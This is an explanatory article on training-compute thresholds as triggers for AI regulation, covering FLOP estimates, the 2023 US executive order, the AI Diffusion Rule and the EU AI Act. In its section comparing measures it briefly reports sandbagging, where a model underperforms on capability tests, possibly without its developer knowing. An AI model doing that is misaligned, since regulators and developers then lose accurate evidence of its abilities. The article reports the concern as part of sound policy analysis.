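# Training Compute and Model Size as Triggers for AI Regulation, and the Dispute Between Open-Weight and Frontier Developers

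## What training compute, model size and open weights are

Some rules on artificial intelligence apply to a particular use, such as hiring or lending, regardless of the software. Since 2023 governments have also written rules for the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. These rules cover only some models, usually those trained with more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations, called a compute threshold. Developers of those models take on extra duties, such as testing them for dangerous abilities or notifying a regulator. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, set one at 10^26.

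Lawmakers can hardly avoid drawing a line between the AI models a law covers and those it doesn't, because there are so many models and they differ so much. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Hugging Face, the main public library of downloadable models, hosts more than 200,000 that generate text, and that some of the ten most downloaded are about 400 times the size of others. Developers disagree about how to choose which models to cover, and part of the dispute is between companies that publish their models for anyone to download and companies that sell access to the largest ones. The dispute involves a few technical terms, and two of them, model size and training compute (the amount of computation used to train a model), are easy to confuse.

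### Parameters, tokens and operations

A language model is a long list of numbers and a fixed procedure for combining them with input text. The numbers are called parameters, or weights, and the model's size is the number of parameters it has. Training sets their values. The developer feeds in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts which token comes next. The training program compares that prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. A large training run repeats this over trillions of tokens.

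Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that whole process. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Their example is Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a thousand A100s would take a year of continuous use to perform 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting enough newer chips for such a run would cost about $7 million.

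A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters that take part in processing each token, and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the 6 by counting the operations per parameter for each training token. The forward pass, which produces the model's estimate, takes 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which corrects the model, requires about twice as many. Two of those 4 operations work out how the parameter should change, and the other two carry the error signal back to the previous layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, still teaches the same rule.

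The formula leaves out the computation used for attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the tokens before it. This computation grows with the length of the text. For most training so far, the omission has been small, as the first of the two examples below shows.

### Two models, two rankings

Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's own paper, it has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. It is a dense model, which means that every parameter works on every token, so N is the full 405 billion:

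6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same figure. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) redid the calculation with attention and long documents included and got 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published its V3 model in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives it 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. But V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Much of its network consists of small blocks, the "experts", and a routing step sends each token through only a few of them. About 37 billion parameters are active for any one token, and only those do any arithmetic, so N is 37 billion:

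6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

V3 is about two-thirds larger than Llama 3.1 405B but took less than a tenth of the compute. A law covering models above 500 billion parameters would therefore apply to V3 but not Llama, while a threshold of 10^25 operations would do the reverse. Using all 671 billion parameters to calculate V3's compute would give 6 × 10^25 operations, eighteen times too much, and wrongly suggest that V3 took more compute than Llama.

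This also occurs among other models and in other years. The table lists six models in order of size, with compute calculated with the same formula. The figures for the three oldest, all dense, come from an appendix to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), and those for the newest come from DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Model | Parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
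|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.6 × 10^23 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 280 billion | 0.325 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

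Gopher is four times the size of Chinchilla but took slightly less compute to train, because Chinchilla's developer used the compute to train on more text instead of adding parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is four times the size of Llama 3.1 405B and took about a quarter of the compute. Size is also easy to change after training. Heim and Koessler note that a developer can prune a model, deleting parameters that contribute little, without necessarily making it less capable.

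The compute figures are approximate and cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. During post-training, the developer then teaches the model to follow instructions and improves particular skills. Erben and colleagues guess that teaching Llama 3.1 405B to follow instructions added about 1% to its compute. An addition that small usually wouldn't matter, but it might for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose pre-training alone comes within about 3% of 10^25.

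Training compute can also be estimated without knowing the model's design. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe a method that multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieved. In one of the guidelines' examples, the developer of a language model with a billion parameters reported 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At half the chip's peak of 989 trillion operations a second, that is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. For 23 models where both methods were possible, Erben and colleagues found that the two results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The European Commission accepts any method the developer judges accurate to within 30%. The thresholds in the EU act and the US order were ten times apart, and an error of 30% doesn't change which side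 of a threshold most models fall on.

Training compute does not include inference compute, the computation a finished model uses each time it answers. Inference requires only the forward pass, which takes about 2 operations per active parameter per token, or about 810 billion for each token Llama 3.1 405B reads or writes and 74 billion for DeepSeek-V3. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses roughly a hundred times as much inference compute as it would if it replied in 100 tokens, but its training compute is the same. The distinction has become more important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than a hundred independent experts, found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from larger models alone.

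### What scaling laws predict

The expectation that a count of operations can indicate danger rests on scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models, from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion, and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss fell along a smooth curve as parameters, data or compute increased. It falls slowly with compute. By their formula, ten times the compute, used efficiently, lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes roughly a million times the compute. The result was important because the curve was regular enough for a developer to train small models and forecast how well a large one would predict text. Erben and colleagues show the same broad trend in data on 231 language models, with larger training runs reaching lower loss.

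But loss is an average over all kinds of text, so scaling laws do not predict whether a model can do the specific things lawmakers worry about, such as breaking into a computer network. One reason is that steady improvement on each step of a task can look like a sudden jump on the whole task. Suppose a task takes ten steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes about one attempt in nine, while a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes six in ten. Heim and Koessler observe that many apparent leaps in ability depend in this way on how finely one measures. On some tasks, performance even fell for a while as models got larger. Erben and colleagues conclude that compute is a weak guide to performance averaged over many tasks and an unreliable one for any single task. Harm is harder still to predict, since it depends not only on a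 model's abilities but also on who wants to misuse it and how well defended their targets are. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds but still call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

### Closed, open-weight and fully open

A developer can release or withhold a model's weights regardless of how much compute was used to train it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and outsiders send requests through a website or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and modify it. A fully open release also includes the training data and code, so that others could in principle rebuild the model from scratch.

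Few of the strongest models are that open. Özcan and colleagues note that many releases described as "open" leave out the data or much of the code, so they avoid calling them "open source", which in software means that anyone may inspect, change and pass on the code. Licences also vary. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B under its own licence, with conditions on use. Such conditions are hard to enforce once the files are public. Özcan and colleagues cite as an example the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade.

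The weights matter more for regulation than the other parts, because whoever holds them can retrain the model cheaply. According to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), open weights give users a model that no provider can alter or withdraw, and let researchers do safety work that is impossible without the weights. AISI also says that the developer permanently loses the means that closed developers have to spot misuse, repair safeguards, cut off a user or take the model down, and that a user can remove the safeguards and run a copy without monitoring.

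"Open-weight" therefore describes how a company releases a model, and "frontier" describes how capable the model is. A company can be both an open-weight and a frontier developer, although people often use the terms as if they named opposing camps. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 of the best chips then on the market, reported that it performed about as well as GPT-4, and published the weights. OpenAI, which built its business on closed models, has released open-weight ones under the name GPT-OSS. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* treats this as a significant shift for the company.

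Still, the two groups do not overlap completely, because the best open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro is three to six months behind in reasoning. AISI found a gap of four to seven months in cyberattack and defence skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Whether a developer half a year behind the leaders counts as a frontier developer is partly a matter of definition, which a law has to settle.

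### Three kinds of trigger

Lawmakers have three main candidates for the condition that brings a model or its developer under a rule.

- **Training compute.** The rule applies above a set number of operations. The developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can help to check it.
- **Company size.** The rule applies to developers above a set revenue or research budget. This is a fact about the firm and not about any one model, and it comes from the firm's accounts.
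- **Tested capability.** The rule applies to a model that can do certain things, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software or guiding a novice towards a biological weapon. Evaluators find out by giving the model standard sets of problems, or by having specialists try to draw the ability out of it. They need at least a partly trained model to work on.

Laws can also use other triggers. An annex to the EU act lists further criteria for the Commission to weigh, including a model's parameter count and its number of business users. European law on online platforms already identifies the largest by audience, with a threshold of 45 million monthly users. Lawmakers can also combine conditions. They can require two at once, so that a rule covers only rich companies with large models, or apply them in sequence. Heim and Koessler propose using compute to select models for closer scrutiny, then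 capability tests to determine what their developers must do.

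## The 2023 US executive order and the case for compute as a first filter

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), an Institute for Law & AI paper by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, the order contained the first compute threshold that any government had put into effect. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders had already proposed a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, as a starting point for governing superintelligent AI. The same month, Microsoft suggested that a compute threshold might be the best option then available for deciding which models to regulate.

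### What the order required

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from developers and from the owners of large groups of chips. The text in the Federal Register (2023) set these provisional thresholds:

| Covered | Threshold | What the company had to report |
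|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | Training plans, security of the weights, results of safety tests |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | The same |
| Computing clusters | A peak of 10^20 operations per second in one data centre with fast internal links | Existence, location and total computing power |

The safety tests were red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully. The Commerce Department's standards agency was to write guidance on them. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run for certain dangers, including a model's ability to replicate itself, to find and exploit software flaws, and to help people outside governments obtain biological weapons.

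The cluster threshold is equivalent to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At full speed, a cluster that size would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days. With a list of such clusters, officials would know in advance who could carry out a run above the model threshold. The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. The provisional threshold for "large" was again 10^26 operations.

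Under the order, a company could train and release a model above the threshold without a licence or other approval. It did not have to test the model or protect the weights, only to report what it had done. Heim and Koessler think this requirement still put strong pressure on companies, because one with no tests to report would look irresponsible to the regulator.

The main threshold, roughly five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, was aimed at future models. As of July 2024, nine months after the order, no developer had officially reported a model above it, though one biological model appeared to exceed the lower threshold.

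That lower threshold was harder to defend. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 10^23 operations cost about $70,000 in chip time, which many university laboratories could afford. Heim and Koessler were also unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense in biology at all, because researchers have done little work on scaling laws for biological models and data quality seems to matter more there. Pistillo and colleagues point out that a developer could train a general model on every known protein sequence and escape both thresholds, as long as training took fewer than 10^26 operations and most of the data was not biological sequences.

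In September 2024 Commerce proposed a detailed rule to implement the reporting duties. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. A June 2026 order covered some of the same tasks but left oversight of advanced models voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### Why count compute

The order didn't explain why it used operations rather than some other measure. The fullest defence of that choice is in the papers by Heim and Koessler and by Pistillo and colleagues. Lennart Heim co-wrote both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent teams would be. Both papers start from the problem that a regulator has to decide which models to examine before anyone knows what they can do. A few models might cause harm on a large scale, but most will not.

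Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can pose greater risks, though both relationships are approximate. Heim and Koessler add that people use more capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, so a failure affects more people. They admit that more capable models also fail less often, and that nobody has the data to say which effect is larger.

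Post-training further weakens the link between compute and ability. By the estimates Pistillo and colleagues cite, it can improve a model as much as increasing its training compute 5 to 30 times, while using very little compute. Heim and Koessler would leave it out of the count, partly because outside developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and someone would have to recalculate the total each time. They suggest that regulators could instead account for it by lowering the threshold, perhaps by a factor of ten. Shortly before the first reasoning models came out, they also predicted that post-training would not let a model catch up with others trained on orders of magnitude more compute.

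Training compute is a single number, a count of operations that stays comparable across chips and years, while a benchmark goes out of date once most models do well on it. The industry has no standard for counting operations, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that companies might find "creative ways" to do the accounting. Heim and Koessler think the exact method matters little as long as the largest training runs keep growing about fourfold a year. Erben and colleagues found that two ways of counting differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which equals about three months of growth at that rate.

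**A compute threshold is hard to evade.** With a given design and training method, a developer who uses less compute gets a worse model, and so presumably a less dangerous one. As methods improve, later models can match earlier ones with less compute. Heim and Koessler treat this as ordinary progress rather than evasion, but it has the same effect on a fixed threshold. Pistillo and colleagues mention more deliberate ways around a threshold, such as training several models that each stay below it and combining their outputs, or moving the work to a country with looser rules.

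Developers know how much compute a training run will use before it starts, because a run costing tens of millions of dollars requires them to plan how many chips they need and for how long. A rule based on compute can therefore apply during training. This matters most for security, since protections added after training can't undo an earlier theft of the weights.

Outsiders can check how much compute a developer used. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, and a regulator could convert their records into a rough count of operations without seeing the model's design or training data. Checking is easier because a few large providers dominate the cloud market. It would be harder if a developer owned its chips. Researchers have proposed chips that record their own use for such cases, but the records would have to be tamper-proof.

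Training compute tracks the cost of training. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, counting only chip rental for the final run. That is probably too low. It assumes an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic, and the figure works out only if the chips run at about 70% of their peak speed. At 50%, the cost would be about $100 million. A university department or small start-up couldn't afford either sum, so a threshold at that level wouldn't affect them, even without a special exemption.

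That protection weakens over time because the amount of compute a dollar buys has been doubling about every two years. A training run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost roughly a fifth of that five years later. Pistillo and colleagues report that only two models had passed 10^23 operations in 2017, and more than 200 had by the time they wrote. A fixed threshold therefore gradually covers smaller companies that lawmakers never meant to regulate.

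### How other measures compare

Heim and Koessler rated eleven possible measures against these properties, in what they call a first-pass ranking. The table shows their ratings for compute and three of the others.

| Measure | Tracks risk | Easy to measure | Hard to evade | Known in advance | Outsiders can check | Tracks cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High | High |
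| Parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High | Medium to high |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | Before release, but not before training | Medium | Medium to high |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | Sometimes before release, but not before training | Medium | Medium |

Parameter count does no better than compute in any column and does worse in three. Using both would add little, because the compute figure already reflects parameter count.

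Capability tests are closer than compute to what lawmakers care about, but their results are hard to rely on. A model can score well because the test questions were in its training data, and a small change in the wording of a question can change its answer. A bad score may only mean that the testers failed to bring out an ability the model has, so tests are better at showing that a model can do something than at showing that it is harmless.

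A developer who wanted to stay below a capability threshold could also choose more lenient tests or train the model to do badly on them. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and some worry that a model might do it without its developer's knowledge. Heim and Koessler rate ease of measurement as "medium", which seems generous given that they call testing "very challenging".

The number of users helps estimate the harm from accidents, since a fault in a popular product harms more people. It is much less useful for estimating the harm one attacker could do with a stolen copy, and nobody knows the number until after release. The developer of an open-weight model may never know it, because people run their own copies without reporting back.

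Heim and Koessler didn't rate revenue, but it can be judged by the same criteria. It is in a company's accounts, auditors check it, and it is known before training begins. It also spares small firms more directly than compute does. But it is a poor guide to risk. A supermarket chain has enormous revenue and may train only a small model to forecast sales, while a start-up with rich investors can train a frontier model before it has sold anything. Revenue is also the same for a company's most powerful model and its weakest. A company could try to put its AI work into a subsidiary with little income, so a law would have to count the whole group's revenue. Revenue is therefore more useful as a second condition than as the only one. Pistillo and colleagues similarly suggest adding a cost test to a compute threshold, so that the law doesn't spread to smaller developers as chips get cheaper.

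The ranking also includes direct estimates of risk. Of the measures a regulator could have before any harm occurs, these are the only ones Heim and Koessler rate simply "high" for tracking risk. But there is little history to base an estimate on and a vast number of ways things might go wrong, so they think such estimates should inform decisions but not yet determine them.

### What a threshold should decide

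The case for compute depends on using it only as a first filter. Both papers say that a threshold should identify the models that regulators and developers examine first, but should not determine which safeguards those models need. Heim and Koessler argue that, in general, cruder measures should trigger cheaper and less final duties. Notifying a regulator costs little, and testing costs little compared with a training run. A ban on release is more expensive and more final, and in their view it should depend on the test results.

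They compare this with how the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risk. The agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration is above a set level, and does a fuller study only if it is. They also think most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute, because a hiring program can discriminate regardless of how much compute was used to train it, and a small model can infringe copyright as easily as a large one.

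They allow some exceptions. A developer might have to secure the weights of any model above the threshold as a precaution, then be allowed to relax that security if tests showed the model was harmless. They would also accept stricter duties based on compute alone if the threshold were high enough to affect only a handful of rich companies.

Executive Order 14110 mostly fitted this plan because it required reports. Its threshold of 10^26 operations also fitted. Heim and Koessler distinguish thresholds below, at and above the level of the best current models, and in 2024 they put the highest of the three at 10^26 to 10^27 operations. A threshold that high covers very few models, but they are the ones whose abilities nobody has seen before. A lower threshold is safer but covers many models that turn out to be harmless, which burdens the regulator as well as developers.

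The main weakness of using compute as a first filter is that the second stage can't catch dangerous models that the first misses, because no one is obliged to run capability tests on models below the threshold. Pistillo and colleagues note one remedy, used in the EU act, which is to let the regulator also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent to those of models above it. This helps only if the regulator has some other way of finding out about the model.

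The threshold also has to change over time, and it isn't obvious whether it should go up or down. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, because the same amount of compute then produces a more capable model. But more efficient training also lets more small developers reach any given level of ability, and a lower threshold would cover still more of them. Evidence that existing models are safe, or better defences against misuse, would be reasons to raise it. The order let Commerce update its thresholds "as needed on a regular basis" but gave no method for doing so. Heim and Koessler thought someone should review them at least every couple of months.

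Neither paper says much about how developers release their models, but Pistillo and colleagues suggest that open models may need a lower threshold for some requirements, because other people can train them further and the developer can't take them back. The next federal rule to use the 10^26 threshold was instead more lenient toward open models.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned exports of advanced chips, but it also added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies would need permission to send these weights abroad, for example to store them in a foreign data centre. Foreign customers could still use the models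 through apps and programming interfaces.

The bureau was worried about the theft of model weights. It expected advanced models to help people with little expertise develop weapons of mass destruction, and to support powerful cyberattacks. Stolen weights can be copied and sent anywhere instantly, whereas smuggled chips have to be moved physically. The bureau also thought American developers would need to keep their models in some foreign data centres to serve customers well, so it chose licences and security conditions rather than a ban.

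The control applied to closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Exporting their weights to any country required a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse unless the destination was one of eighteen allies and partners, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI and Controls on Advanced Computing*. An exception let companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries export without a licence, though not to countries under an arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The control also covered some weights that foreign companies produced abroad using advanced chips made with American technology.

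The new rule relied more heavily on compute than the two papers recommend. The 2023 order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the new rule required a licence or an exception before a closed model above that threshold could be exported. The bureau would consider the model's performance and destination only when it reviewed an application. The rule might still fall under Heim and Koessler's exception for very high thresholds, since so few companies could afford a training run of that size.

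Open weights needed no licence, however much compute had gone into them. The bureau said this was consistent with its general practice, and cited a July 2024 report on open weights by another Commerce agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) describes two further exemptions. One was for closed models "less powerful" than the most powerful published model, measured in training operations. The other was for closed models that a company had built on published weights, as long as the extra training used no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the training total, whichever was higher.

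Together, these exemptions made the threshold depend on what open-weight developers released. If one of them published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, every closed model trained with between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 operations would become exempt, including those of its competitors. This makes some sense, because guarding a model achieves little if an adversary can download a stronger one. But the exemption compared models by training operations rather than ability. If the published model had matched the best closed models with only 5 × 10^25 operations, no closed model above the 10^26 threshold would have become exempt.

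The exemption for open weights is harder to reconcile with the bureau's own reasoning. If a company that did not qualify for the exception had trained the world's strongest model on American chips, it would have needed a licence to move the weights to a guarded data centre in a country off the list, and the bureau expected to refuse that licence. Yet, on paper at least, the company would have needed no licence to put the same weights on a public website, where anyone in China could download them. The argument about models that are already public doesn't cover this case, since nobody could have downloaded an equally strong model before.

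Few companies would probably have acted on this. Publishing the weights to avoid paperwork would have meant giving away a product that cost perhaps $100 million in chip time alone. The American companies with the largest closed models could generally use the exception anyway. The incentive would have mattered most to a company outside the allied countries, or to one already undecided about whether to publish.

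The rule was never tested in practice. When the bureau issued it, the bureau believed that no existing model met the conditions for control, and companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025. That month, under the Trump administration, the bureau announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and told its officials not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

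## The EU AI Act's line at 10^25 operations

By May 2025 the US government had dropped both federal rules that used a threshold of 10^26 operations. The European Union has kept its threshold, which is ten times lower and has heavier consequences. A developer that uses more than 10^25 operations to train a model must test it for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers that don't comply.

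### From an operation count to legal duties

The Act has two tiers of rules for general-purpose models. The lower tier applies to all of them. The upper tier adds duties for models "with systemic risk", which roughly means models with the most advanced capabilities, which could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security.

The Act defines a general-purpose model only as one that can competently do many different tasks, so the European Commission added a rough numerical test in its guidelines of July 2025. A model normally counts if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. A model that can only play chess or transcribe speech doesn't count, however much compute it took to train. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, but they don't bind developers, and the EU's Court of Justice has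 final authority to interpret the Act.

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, places a model in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities unless the developer shows otherwise.

Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model passes the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before pre-training starts, so a notification can be due before the model exists. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer has to keep tracking the total, because later training also counts.

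A developer can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as managing a risk that still exists. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case. They end if the Commission accepts the argument, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

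This right matters more as time passes, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best current models. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations was near the frontier in 2023, but a new one trained with the same compute in 2026 may not be. The Commission says it expects the standard to rise and will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in the upper tier. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

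*Article 55*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, sets out the extra duties. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay. The table lists these duties beside the general ones.

| Duty | Closed model, lower tier | Open-source model, lower tier | Any model with systemic risk |
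|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

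### The relief for open-source models

Article 53 exempts open-source developers from preparing technical documentation for regulators and information for companies that build on their models. A separate article exempts them from appointing a representative.

The Commission gives two reasons for exempting open models from some duties. These models help research and the European economy, and a developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use has already been fairly transparent. But weights reveal little about what data the developer used or whether it respected copyright, so the duties on those two subjects remain.

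The relief ends once a model counts as a systemic risk. The guidelines say only that an open licence is then "not sufficient" to exempt the developer. This is probably because the documentation for regulators has to cover how the developer trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, which nobody can work out from the weights. A regulator can do without this information for a model that is unlikely to cause serious harm, but not easily for one that might, and publishing the weights doesn't reduce the risk.

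The Act places the same duties on developers of open and closed models in the upper tier. But it calls for them to keep reducing risk for as long as a model is in use, which is harder for open-model developers because they no longer control the copies.

Many open-weight models don't qualify for the relief. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, with narrow exceptions for crediting the developer, sharing on the same terms and proportionate safety restrictions. A model is disqualified if its licence bans commercial use or requires very large companies to obtain a separate licence. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The developer also can't charge for access, though it can sell optional support.

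### How the threshold came out of the 2023 talks

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI by its uses and had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on every developer of a "foundation model", then the usual term for such models. That autumn Spain, which was chairing the talks for the member states, proposed a compromise with light duties for most models and heavier ones for the most powerful.

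France, Germany and Italy came out against it in November, and the talks stalled. In a joint paper they called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. They wanted the law to regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying models. France and Germany hoped that their own start-ups, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, would compete with the American companies.

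Mistral was a few months old and had published its first open-weight model in September. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the law should regulate products. He compared a model to a programming language, which governments don't regulate even though people can write malware in it. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and owned shares in it, also campaigned against rules for models.

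The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. The duties were binding, so the three governments had lost on their main demand. But the heavier duties started at 10^25 operations, far more than Mistral had used for any model it had published, and open-source models were exempted from some duties. Developers could also show that they complied by following a code of practice, which preserved part of the self-regulation idea. Very few models were above the threshold then. GPT-4 was probably one, at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, and Google's Gemini Ultra was another, at about 5 × 10^25.

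Less than three months later, Mistral released Mistral Large, its strongest model so far, as a closed model and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled because they had understood the company to be arguing for European independence and open source.

### Which operations count

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100. If it builds on existing weights or merges several models, it has to add the compute that went into those weights or models.

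Developers can leave safety tests, failed experiments and research that only added to their staff's knowledge out of the total. They can also leave out the generation of publicly available synthetic data and the training of helper models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning. An operation counts the same whatever its numerical precision, so a developer can't lower its total by using 8-bit arithmetic instead of 16-bit.

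The rules are generous to distillation, in which one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). The student's total includes the compute the teacher uses to write the training text, but not the compute that trained the teacher. If Llama 3.1 405B wrote a trillion tokens for a smaller model, that would add about 8 × 10^23 operations to the smaller model's total, or about 2% of the compute Meta used to train Llama.

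These details matter most for models close to the threshold. The pre-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, fell only about 3% short of 10^25 operations. Generating about three trillion tokens of private synthetic data, at 98 billion operations per token, would close that gap, as would training on about a trillion more tokens. The 30% error that the Commission allows is ten times the gap. For a model like this, how the compute is counted could determine whether the open-source relief applies.

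### When a modifier becomes the provider

Open weights raise a further problem because thousands of people may retrain the same model. The Act puts its duties on the "provider", normally the company that developed the model and put it on the EU market. Uploading weights to a public repository can count as putting them on the market, even if they are free.

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a new provider only if the change significantly alters the model's capabilities or risks. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. A new provider's duties under the lower tier cover only the modification. But if the original model counted as a systemic risk, the modified one does too, and its new provider must notify the Commission and take on all the extra duties.

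Suppose a company fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B on 10 billion tokens of legal documents:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^9) ≈ 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP

Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and the company would become a provider if it used a third of that, about 1.3 × 10^25. It has used about one five-hundredth of that threshold. To reach it, the company would have to train on 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of Meta's 15.6 trillion, which would cost roughly $9 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. The Commission admits that few modifications are this large and says the rule is mainly for the future.

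If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute, and the model has systemic risk, the guidelines use a third of 10^25 operations instead. For Llama, that would be 1.4 trillion tokens. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore make the rule stricter for companies that build on its model.

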